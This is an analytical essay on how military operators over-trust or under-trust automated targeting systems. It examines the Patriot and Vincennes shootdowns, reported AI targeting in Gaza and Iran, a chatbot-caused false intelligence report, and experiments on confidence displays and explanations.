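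An operator who trusts the software less may have good reason to rely on it more if she is less accurate herself. A third operator who expects the software to be right only 65 percent of the time, but would be right only 55 percent of the time alone, should also switch to its answer when they disagree, because it would be right in about 60 percent of those cases. Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment partly followed this logic. Those who got every practice aircraft wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those who got all five right.

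Some of the divergence comes from the setting in which people answer. Lushenko expects social pressure to have a powerful effect in the military, because leaders set the norms for how their subordinates adopt AI. An officer may praise a system in a survey because her commander supports it, or criticise it because her colleagues admire scepticism. On duty, her commander may order her to use a system she would have rated 2 out of 5. A survey rating cannot show whether she would refuse the order, use the system and check every output, or use it without checking.

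Testers would close part of this gap if they asked operators to forecast both the software's accuracy in particular conditions and their own accuracy without it. If a gunner expects to be right about people carrying cameras 90 percent of the time but manages only 32 percent, she may reject the software's correct labels because she trusts herself too much, even if she judges the software's accuracy correctly.

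## What accident investigations show about over-trust and under-trust

Accident investigators can study decisions that people made with real weapons while they believed they were under attack, which no experiment can reproduce. But they have to infer what those people trusted, often from the memories of people who have just learned that they killed someone by mistake. The best-documented cases include two allied aircraft that American Patriot batteries shot down during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and the Iranian airliner that the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down in 1988.

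### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry. They had about a minute to decide. Their equipment sent the aircraft an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, which should trigger a coded reply, but received none, and the crew fired, killing the pilot and navigator.

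The battery crew had followed their rules of engagement, and the inquiry found many contributory causes. The computer's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles covered types from around the world, not just the threat from Iraq, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew knew little about what else was in the air.

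The inquiry also criticised the crew's training. The Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and focused their lessons on generic threats rather than false alarms. If this crew had waited to fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The missing IFF reply must have looked like confirmation, but the computer already used the lack of a reply as one of its criteria for a hostile missile, so the crew were counting the same evidence twice. A second, unencrypted kind of IFF, which all coalition aircraft used, might have given them a separate check, but the battery had not loaded the codes. The fault in the Tornado may have prevented that reply too.

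*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that American Patriot batteries fired at 11 targets during the invasion, nine ballistic missiles and two allied aircraft. The Tornado was the only one of the 11 that the system had classified as an anti-radiation missile. Patriot's success against ballistic missiles was therefore no evidence that its anti-radiation missile classification was reliable, and a crew that trusted the system as a whole had no good reason to trust that classification.

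The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, pointed to the low base rate of ballistic missiles, with nine arriving among some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. Two mistakes in 41,000 flights is an error rate of about 0.005 percent, but two of the 11 engagements, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft. Here too, a low error rate did not make a "missile" label reliable. The board considered Patriot's largely automatic operation suitable for heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to this war.

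### The order to get ready

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) writes that after the Tornado shootdown, commanders apparently wanted a second look before a battery fired. Batteries left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and led the Army's study of the human causes of the shootdowns.

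Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for its target with its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

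The director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot in the rush. He did not think he was ordering a shot, so he did not decide to trust the software with one. To find this problem, a tester would have had to ask him what would happen when a launcher became ready. Giving him a questionnaire about trust or asking him to forecast the system's accuracy would not have revealed it.

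Over-trust better describes what the Army had done over the previous decade. Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War encouraged the Army to rely on the automatic mode, and it then gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people. Hawley reports that operational tests had shown that the system sometimes misclassified what it tracked. Developers did not fully correct the problem and operators' training did not cover it, so operators had less reason to check whether the system had confused an aircraft with a missile. The Army's own board of inquiry complained that training emphasised "rote drills" over judgement.

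Hawley had warned the Army about these dangers in an unpublished paper in 1992, so his explanation is not simply hindsight. An Army investigator told him that he had predicted everything that happened. But he could not have predicted how often such accidents would happen, and he has an obvious interest in an explanation that proves him right.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific approval. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives before a battery could get approval, so the decision effectively took Patriot out of the fight. The Iraqis fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so there was no accident to investigate. If they had fired more, the restriction could have led to more deaths than the two mistaken shots.

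### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's memories with data from the ship's Aegis combat system.

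| Time (GMT) | Distance and altitude in the ship's data | What the crew believed and did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 nautical miles, just after take-off | An operator marks the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:48 | 44 nautical miles, 2,500 feet | Warnings to the aircraft begin within the next minute or so |
| 06:50 | 34 nautical miles, 6,160 feet | An operator reports a military IFF code that the crew associate with Iranian F-14 fighters |
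| 06:51 | 29 nautical miles, 7,000 feet | The ship tells headquarters that it will fire at 20 miles unless the "F-14" turns away. An officer calls out that it may be an airliner, and the captain raises his hand to acknowledge this |
| 06:52 | 20 nautical miles, about 10,000 feet | The captain holds fire |
| 06:53 | 16 nautical miles, 11,230 feet | Late in this minute, an operator begins to report that the aircraft is descending |
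| 06:54 | 10 nautical miles, 12,950 feet | The captain turns the firing key |

The missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet and killed about 290 people. The plane had been climbing steadily inside its air corridor. Captain Will Rogers had known about it for roughly three minutes and 40 seconds, while he was also directing the fight against the boats. One of the ship's two guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots had thrown books and equipment around the control room.

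Writers on automation often cite the Vincennes as a case of people rejecting a machine that was right. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, say that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but that the crew did not seem to recognise this. The investigation confirms that Aegis recorded the climb, but not that it identified an airliner. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types. Its data included the airliner's real IFF code, but in a mode that military aircraft can also use.

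The mistaken belief that the aircraft was an F-14 also began with an equipment reading. An operator selected Flight 655 on his console as it left the airport and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The device that displayed IFF replies did not automatically follow the selected aircraft, so it kept monitoring the area near the airport. It probably picked up a signal from a military aircraft on the ground there, because atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far. The operator attributed this real signal to Flight 655. The crew therefore relied too much on one equipment reading and too little on others.

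There is also no evidence that Rogers saw the correct altitude and refused to believe it. The large screens in front of him could not show altitude in real time, and he normally left the smaller readouts to operators better trained to read them. He also took some machine evidence seriously, and held fire at 20 miles because the ship had detected no radar signals from a fighter. His main adviser on air defence could have read the altitude from the console in front of him, but instead passed on an increasingly agitated operator's reports of a dive. The adviser later told investigators, referring to his colleagues, "I had no reason to doubt them."

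The case is therefore weak evidence of algorithm aversion, since someone who does not look at a display may still trust it completely. The clearer failure was that officers trusted other people's reports without checking them against the machine. The commander at headquarters also relied on the ship's identification when he agreed that the ship could fire after a warning. He had no usable live data link, so his approval added no independent check.

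Investigators could not determine why the operator reported a descent. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that he was so convinced he was watching an attack that he unconsciously made the data fit. Investigators also thought he might have called out the distance, which was falling, and others took it for the altitude, or that he might have mixed up the two numbers on his display. The first explanation mainly involves stress and expectation. The other two involve how the ship displayed and passed on numbers, which designers could change without altering anyone's trust in Aegis.

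The senior officers who reviewed the evidence also disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had used only the computer's data. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last report of a dive might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that altitude had determined the decision to fire, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked the ship.

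### Weapons on standby

The year before, Iraqi missiles had hit the frigate USS Stark and killed 37 sailors while the ship's close-range defensive gun was on standby. The standby setting alone doesn't establish under-trust. A crew may leave a weapon on standby because they see no threat, are waiting for an order, or fear that it will fire at something harmless. Only the last reason involves distrust of the weapon, and it is under-trust only if the weapon is safer than they think.

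The Stark's effect on the Vincennes is easier to establish. New rules of engagement emphasised that commanders did not have to wait to be shot at, and Fogarty listed the attack on the Stark among the influences on Rogers's decision. Commanders had good reason to want crews to defend themselves sooner, but doing so also made crews more likely to fire at a harmless aircraft. The Air Force's restriction on Patriot made mistaken firing less likely but increased the risk that crews would fail to stop a real attack.

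### How the Army and Navy used their systems

Like Patriot, Aegis can be set to fire at incoming threats without a human decision. Kahn and colleagues compare the two to argue that an organisation's rules and training can encourage or reduce automation bias. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode. On Aegis ships, several trained sailors help identify an aircraft and can do so manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. Navy training material also warned that parts of the equipment could fail. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army favoured the system's decisions while the Navy favoured people's, and that either approach can lead to disaster.

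The Navy's scepticism about its equipment did not necessarily make its crews slower to shoot. The 1991 training manual that Kahn and colleagues quote warns that IFF equipment may be working badly, and advises crews to get as many aircraft as possible to the contact. But it says that if time is short and the correct reply does not come, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." A Tornado with a broken IFF would have been in as much danger under that rule as it was from the Patriot crew. The manual appeared three years after the Vincennes shootdown, so it is poor evidence of how the ship's crew had trained.

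Part of the difference may come from design. Aegis crews can switch on automatic functions separately, such as one that sends IFF queries within a chosen area and one that fires at threats meeting set conditions. Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all or nothing, with few points where operators can influence an engagement. An army that adopted the Navy's training but kept Patriot's controls might therefore benefit less than the comparison suggests.

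Human confirmation did not prevent the Tornado shootdown either. A few accidents do not show which service made mistakes more often, because that comparison also requires knowing how many aircraft each tracked and under what conditions. In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, the USS Gettysburg, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. The shootdown alone does not show whether the crew relied too much on software, on each other or on neither.

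### What Petrov's decision proves

Stanislav Petrov's dismissal of the Soviet missile warning in 1983 is the best-known case of justified distrust. *Army of None*, a book about autonomous weapons, recounts that the Soviet Union was already on alert because its forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier and it feared retaliation. Some people recommend Petrov's judgement as a model for human oversight because he was right, but one correct decision cannot show that his trust in the system was appropriate. Suppose a real attack comes on one night in 10,000 and a false alarm on one night in 1,000. An officer who dismissed every alarm would be right about ten times in 11 without any insight, but he would also dismiss the real attack. To judge whether Petrov reasoned well, one would need to know what evidence he had besides the alarm and whether he would have believed a true one.

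### What inquiries cannot show

Investigators know the outcome, so they can easily see warnings that were much less obvious at the time. The Army's board recommended reprimanding the tactical director in the F/A-18 case because it thought he had enough evidence to stop the interceptor after launch. Hawley calls this an obvious example of hindsight bias. Fogarty instead judged Rogers by what his crew had told him and found that he had acted prudently. That approach avoids hindsight bias, but it can excuse a commander for believing reports he had the means to check.

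Memories also change after an accident. Some of the Vincennes crew recalled the airliner at 7,800 feet around the time of the launch or the hit. According to the recordings, it passed through that altitude 33 seconds after the missile struck, as it fell into the sea. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Crowe had first told the public the aircraft was diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet. Without the recordings, investigators might have concluded that the crew had read their displays correctly.

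Investigators could reconstruct many operators' actions from those recordings, but not what Rogers and his two most senior assistants had done at their consoles. They had to infer from testimony what these officers had looked at and whom they had believed. The Navy was also investigating its own ship, and Iran did not supply the flight recorder or wreckage. Conclusions about trust depend more on testimony than conclusions about the airliner's path do, although this does not make the findings wrong.

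Where investigators look also affects what they find. After the destroyer USS John McCain hit an oil tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors, the Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software. *Machine Failing*, a study of how acquisition and software development contribute to accidents, uses that collision and the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns to argue that such failures can start long before a crew takes over.

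The fourth case in *Machine Failing* (2024) is a set of software upgrades during the 2021 airlift from Kabul. Four cases can make it plausible that poor development leads to accidents, but they cannot show how often it does. Inquiries have the same limitation, because armed forces seldom investigate engagements that went well. If the crews in all 11 Patriot engagements accepted the computer's classification without an independent check, that would not by itself explain why two engagements went wrong and nine succeeded. Investigators would also need to find the false tracks that crews noticed and ignored, because human oversight worked in those cases.

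People without automated weapons also attack the wrong targets. In 1983, a Soviet fighter pilot shot down a Korean airliner. In the third friendly-fire incident that the Defense Science Board examined, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy missile system. To say that automation made a mistake more likely, one has to know how often people would have made it without automation.

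The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles from the Vincennes, tracked the same airliner, which allows a rough comparison. The Sides's captain judged that the aircraft was no threat, partly because it gave off no fighter radar signals, and two of his crew identified it as an Iranian civil flight. But unlike the Vincennes, the Sides was not in a gunfight, and the airliner was not flying towards it. Its crew's better judgement may have had more to do with their situation than with how they used their equipment.

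A fair comparison for Patriot would have to count missed missiles as well as friendly aircraft shot down. Hawley considers ballistic missile engagements too complex and too fast for people to control directly, so a crew working by hand might have spared both aircraft but let several missiles through. Researchers could replay recorded tracks to similar crews with different levels of automation and count both kinds of mistake. They would learn much less by waiting for the next war. Even if the Army changed nothing and the chance of a mistaken shootdown stayed at two in 41,000 flights, a second war of the same size would have about a one in seven chance of passing without one.

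## Reports on AI targeting in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran

Most of what the public knows about how people relied on targeting software in Gaza, Iran and Ukraine comes from journalists, who depend on anonymous officers and officials. These sources can describe what went wrong in a particular case, but seldom how often it happened. Their accounts also tend not to distinguish between three causes of error. A person may trust the software too much, an order or quota may leave her no time to check it, or the data may be wrong in a way her usual checks would not reveal.

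### Twenty seconds per target in Gaza

In April 2024 the magazine +972 published *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation of an Israeli system of the same name that marks people as suspected members of armed groups. The investigation reported that the army had used the system to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects for assassination, with little human oversight. One source quoted in an extract (Longreads, 2024) said that officers normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the target was male.

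According to Progressive Hub, the investigation relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and used AI to generate targets. They had first-hand experience, but six people's accounts cannot establish what was normal across an army. Many outlets repeated these accounts without adding independent evidence. Common Dreams, for example, quotes one of the six saying that a person had to verify a target "for just a few seconds".

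The Israeli military confirmed that its intelligence officers use AI but said that the output is only advisory and that people make the key decisions, according to a column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). This is consistent with the officers' accounts, because someone who looks at a name for 20 seconds and approves the strike has made the decision, even if she had no real basis for it.

The officers also said that about 10 percent of the people Lavender marked were not members of Hamas's military wing. Checking a target's sex would catch few of these mistakes. Suppose Lavender lists 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and 95 of those 100 are men. An officer who checks only sex would remove the five women and approve the other 95. Spending an hour on each name would not catch more mistakes if the officer still checked nothing else.

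These officers may not have over-trusted Lavender. If they believed it was right 90 percent of the time, and it was, their trust was appropriate. The fault was in treating 90 percent as good enough to kill someone. By the calculation used earlier for "hostile" labels, that makes sense only if killing the wrong person is at most nine times as bad as sparing a fighter, and the calculation leaves out any relatives and neighbours who die in the same strike.

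Commanders had largely made this choice already. Early in the war, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists and did not require them to examine the intelligence behind each name. A 2021 book had suggested that the army wanted faster approvals. It described a "human bottleneck" both in finding new targets and in approving them, and Abraham identifies its pseudonymous author as the commander of intelligence unit 8200.

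A commander who decides how much evidence the software needs before it lists someone can affect the number of mistaken targets more than an officer who checks the names hastily. Suppose a strict threshold produces 10,000 names, of which 5 percent are wrong, and a looser one adds another 20,000, of which 25 percent are wrong. Officers who approve everything on the strict list approve 500 mistaken targets. The longer list contains 5,500, so officers who check it carefully and catch a fifth of the errors still approve 4,400. An officer who doesn't know the threshold has changed will also keep trusting the names as much as before.

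### Maven and the pace of strikes on Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system built by Palantir, to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

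A rate of a thousand targets a day, or one every 86 seconds, doesn't show how long anyone had to check each target. Fifty teams working around the clock could spend 72 minutes on each one, and planners may have prepared many of the targets before the war. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window for review. He may be right, but neither he nor the Pentagon has published review times. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September raised the same concern.

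Feldstein also warned that a design flaw in such a system can cause outsized problems. An analyst who forgets to check a photograph's date makes one mistake, but software that never checks dates can repeat it for every target it proposes.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, American missiles hit a girls' elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian state media say that 168 children and 14 adults died. By 11 March, The New York Times (2026) was reporting that a military investigation had preliminarily found the United States responsible and that outdated targeting data might have caused the mistake.

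The American military had classified the site years earlier as an Iranian naval facility. Commercial satellite pictures from 2018 show brightly coloured walls and a football pitch there, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, says an American analyst recorded the changes in 2019. But the analyst used a tool with no link to the official target database, and nobody corrected the entry, although staff reviewed the building several times. The imagery used for the strike was reportedly seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019 and may also have shown the football pitch.

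An officer who checked Maven's proposal against the official database would have missed the error, because the database was wrong too, but a recent satellite picture might have shown a school. American doctrine includes an optional step, called target vetting, to test the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder says it is unclear whether Central Command, which ran the campaign, used it.

According to CNN's sources in Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence about possible targets was severely out of date. Two sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that the alerts appeared in the Pentagon's target-development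 platform. If this is right, the commanders rejected a computer's correct warning, which is almost the opposite of automation bias, and might have spared the school if they had trusted the warning more.

American officials cited by 凤凰网 said investigators also found that some people at Central Command had relied too much on AI. Some staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. They may have taken the absence of a warning to mean that the intelligence had been checked. Palantir's spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in it.

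These accounts are compatible if the warnings appeared in a system that those staff did not use, or if commanders dismissed them before passing the targets on. A warning from Maven might have saved the school if no other warning reached the people who approved this strike, but it might have changed nothing if commanders were already ignoring warnings about old intelligence. A correct entry in the database would probably have prevented the strike in either case.

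Headlines have made the dispute look simpler than it is. Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026) summarises Semafor's interviews with former military officials and others familiar with the operation. Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), published six months later, draws on a Bloomberg investigation that also listed flawed intelligence, old imagery and staffing cuts as causes. Accounts also differ on the role of Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic. The Decoder says that Claude, embedded in Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot apparently did not play a decisive part in selecting targets.

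Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision in the Minab strike, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). He is probably right, but this does not establish how much that person relied on Maven, which Bloomberg says recommended the site.

The official inquiry could answer some of these questions, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. The investigating officer reportedly submitted a first version to Central Command in April. By early July, Cohen's sources said, nobody had ordered the usual last stage of a damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. An American official replied that the inquiry was meant to replace that stage and needed more time because the failures went back years. *Lawmakers demand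 Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports growing impatience in Congress. Until the Pentagon publishes the findings, the claim of over-reliance rests on statements from officials whose own organisations may share the blame.

Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and now uses AI more to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. Keating reports that Palantir upgraded Maven to recheck the underlying intelligence before it makes a recommendation. At Minab, such a review would have helped only if it had looked beyond the official database. The Decoder mentions automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps as one way to do this.

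### A false report about a Chinese ship

The clearest account of an individual trusting AI too much concerns a Chinese ship that the American military nearly boarded in spring 2026 because of a false intelligence report. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

Keating thought the CNN article did not make clear exactly how the analyst had used AI, but *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) sets out the main steps. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Armed personnel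 were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and discovered the mistake.

The analyst probably trusted the chatbot too much, but the officers who read the report may not have known that a chatbot had written it. It looked like any other report, so they had no particular reason to doubt it. Their trust in analysts may have been reasonable in general, but it led them to accept the chatbot's mistake. Warning commanders about over-trusting AI would not have helped unless the report was labeled as written by AI.

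Officials caught the error because they went back to the evidence and still had time to stop. They may have checked because the claim surprised them, or they may routinely check intelligence before an operation that could cause a crisis with China. Similar checks may catch other mistakes if this one was routine, but the military was lucky if it depended on someone happening to be suspicious.

One success also doesn't show how many false reports get through. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says that CNN's sources knew of comparable errors and that the services have no common guidelines for catching them. A boarding party would have discovered that this report was false, but an air strike on a building may destroy the evidence of a mistake. Days after the story appeared, three senators demanded investigations into reported AI failures in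 military and intelligence operations, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026).

### Drones in Ukraine

If the Ukrainian account of the strike on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 is right, there was no operator to decide whether to trust the software at the moment of attack. Judging the software more accurately before launch might not have prevented the deaths. Even if the crew had correctly expected it to recognise a propane tank with perfect accuracy, the strike would still have killed the people standing nearby.

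A crew with no radio link to its drone also gets no pictures back. Unless another drone films the attack, the crew may not learn whether its drone hit a fuel tank, a parked car or an empty field. It could launch hundreds of these drones without finding out whether it trusts them too much.

There is less evidence about how Ukrainian crews rely on autonomy, and most of it comes from companies and official tests. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because they are camouflaged. The article compares this with Pentagon figures published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are old for this kind of software, and they have little bearing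 on Minab, where the problem was an outdated record of the building's use.

A pilot who leaves automatic targeting off because it misses most camouflaged vehicles may be right to do so, depending on how well she would do without it. Suppose she would find 80 percent of the vehicles herself with a working video link, and the software would find 45 percent. With a good link, she should do the searching. If jamming cuts the link on half of her flights and leaves her unable to attack, she finds only 40 percent overall, fewer than the software would. She might still have good reason to leave it off if it were more likely than she is to attack a civilian car.

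In the official Ukrainian tests described earlier, pilots left only the last stretch of the attack to the software. This division makes sense if software is better at following a vehicle than at choosing one. But tests and developers' opinions do not show how often pilots switch the software on in combat, or whether they switch it off after seeing it fail.

### Why the field reports and the Israeli experiment differ

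The officers who described Lavender recalled approving almost anything the software proposed. Yet in the experiments by Shandler, Shereshevsky and Gross, Israeli personnel approved fewer strikes when the information came from software than when it came from human analysts. This difference may be partly because the reporters relied on six officers who were willing to talk about a practice that troubled at least some of them.

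Orders may explain more of the difference between officers using Lavender and participants in the experiments. An officer told to confirm only that the target is male cannot act on her doubts, whereas the participants could act on theirs. If orders are the main explanation, Lavender is poor evidence that officers are prone to automation bias. Officers may also stop doubting a system they use every day, which a short experiment would not reveal. If habit is the main explanation, the experiments understate automation bias.

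Armed forces could learn much more from records that their software may already keep. A useful log would record when an officer opened a nomination, which sources she looked at, which warnings she dismissed and whether she approved the nomination. It would also include the confidence threshold in force and the number of nominations waiting. Each cause should leave a different pattern in these records.

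| Main cause | What the log would probably show |
|---|---|
| One person's over-trust | She reviews targets faster and overrides the software less often than colleagues with similar cases, even on quiet days |
| An order or quota | Review times fall across the unit when the order takes effect or the queue grows |
| Bad data | Officers take their time and open the sources provided, but still approve targets that later prove to be wrong |

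For example, if officers spend 20 seconds on each target when 300 are waiting and four minutes when 20 are waiting, they are probably short of time. If they spend 20 seconds in both cases, the workload is not the reason. They may all trust the software too much, or they may have orders not to look further. Interviews and written orders would help distinguish these explanations, as would a comparison with a unit that uses the same software under different rules. For Minab, a record of who dismissed warnings about old intelligence, and on how many targets, would show whether commanders had approved a whole list despite the warnings or one officer had overlooked one alert.

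A count of overrides, like the approval rates in the Israeli experiment, does not show whether officers decided well. Investigators also need to know what the targets really were, including some that officers rejected.

Armed forces therefore have to study their strikes afterwards, including those that seemed to go well. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the answer afterwards, rather than in whether a person or a machine decides.

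## Whether design and training can correct operators' trust

Reviews of past strikes can show that operators trust a system too much or too little, but someone still has to correct that trust. Training people to doubt a machine's wrong outputs in particular is much harder than making them more suspicious of the machine in general, which is fairly easy.

Suppose an operator reviews 200 software recommendations, 160 of them right and 40 wrong. A general warning about the software makes her demand more evidence before accepting any of them, but gives her no new way to spot mistakes. A better remedy would help her distinguish the right recommendations from the wrong ones.

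| | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| Before any remedy | 16 of 160 (10%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| After a general warning | 48 of 160 (30%) | 9 of 40 (23%) |
| After a remedy that helps her tell right from wrong | 16 of 160 (10%) | 9 of 40 (23%) |

Psychologists measure the difference with sensitivity, or d′. It equals z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted), where z converts a share into standard deviations on the normal curve (50 percent becomes 0 and 90 percent becomes 1.28). Sensitivity is about 1.28 in the first two rows and 2.04 in the third. The warning changed only the operator's bias, or how readily she accepts advice of any kind.

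A change in bias can still be worthwhile. The warning prevents 11 acceptances of wrong advice but causes 32 more rejections of right advice. An officer who thinks a wrongful attack is nine times as bad as a missed threat should welcome that change, while a ship's crew who think a missed threat is nine times as bad should not, though both would benefit from greater sensitivity.

### Showing the system's confidence

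A confidence display is meant to make operators doubt the outputs that are most likely to be wrong. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) tested one with 131 students, who chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. Software recommended a vehicle and was right 75 percent of the time. About half of the students also saw whether it was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The experimenters told them, correctly, that "highly" confident recommendations were right 90 percent of the time and "somewhat" confident ones 60 percent.

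The display had no overall benefit. Students who saw it accepted 89 percent of right advice and followed 28 percent of wrong advice, compared with 88 and 27 percent for those who did not. The labels raised and lowered students' trust but did not make them any better at recognising mistakes. When the software was highly confident, they accepted 91 percent of its right advice and followed 36 percent of its wrong advice. When it was only somewhat confident, the figures were 87 and 26 percent.

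Even a person who used the labels well might make more of the most serious mistakes. Without the software, the students chose correctly about 83 percent of the time in practice missions. Suppose a person is equally accurate and her errors are unrelated to the software's. She accepts all highly confident advice and otherwise follows her own judgement. In 100 missions she would make 13 or 14 mistakes, instead of the 17 she would make alone. But she would follow about eight wrong recommendations instead of four, because she would no longer question the confident ones. If those wrong recommendations identified harmless objects as hostile, she would attack about twice as many harmless objects, even though she would be more accurate overall.

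Tatasciore and colleagues describe an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter in which an automated system advised pilots about ice on an aircraft in flight. Pilots who saw the system's current confidence showed less automation bias than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. However, many said they always rejected low-confidence advice, including advice that was right.

These displays also depend on the software's stated confidence matching its accuracy. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) reports that as few as five outputs with misleading confidence lowered people's trust for many later interactions. When the problem affected one type of input, people sensibly lowered their trust for that type. An enemy could deliberately cause such errors with convincing decoys, which may lead the software to report high confidence when it is wrong.

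### Explaining outputs

Each student in the vehicle experiment also did half of the missions with a fuller display, which showed how the software had scored each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain, it had taken into account. With this display, students accepted 91 percent of right advice instead of 86 percent and decided about a second faster. Sensitivity rose from 1.81 to 2.15. But students still followed 27 percent of wrong advice, compared with 28 percent without the fuller display, although they could have found the software's mistakes by checking the display against the map.

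This was a real improvement, because one error fell and the other did not rise, but preventing wrongful attacks would require reducing the other error. Other experiments have had conflicting results on whether that is possible. The review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* describes some in which people became better at both accepting right proposals and rejecting wrong ones. Tatasciore and colleagues cite one by Bhaskara and others in which people with more information rejected less of the wrong advice. They also cite one by Gegoff and others in which more information helped people reject wrong advice from unreliable software but not from reliable software, perhaps because they examined the reliable software's reasoning less closely.

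The effort of checking may explain some of these differences. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), five experiments with 731 people found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when verifying the answer took less effort than doing the task unaided. By that standard, a recent dated photograph of a building is a useful explanation for a target nomination. A chart of the weight the software gave each of 40 data sources probably is not, because the officer would need to redo the analysis to know whether the weights made sense.

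Explanations can also persuade people without helping them spot errors. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. They altered the data so that their software was right only half the time, and showed about half of the participants how each feature of the car had affected the software's estimate. Participants who found the software more transparent switched to its answer more often, and the association was almost the same for right answers (0.174) as for wrong ones (0.173). The researchers suggest that people switched to wrong answers because they had more trust in the software's competence and tended to hold it responsible for the result.

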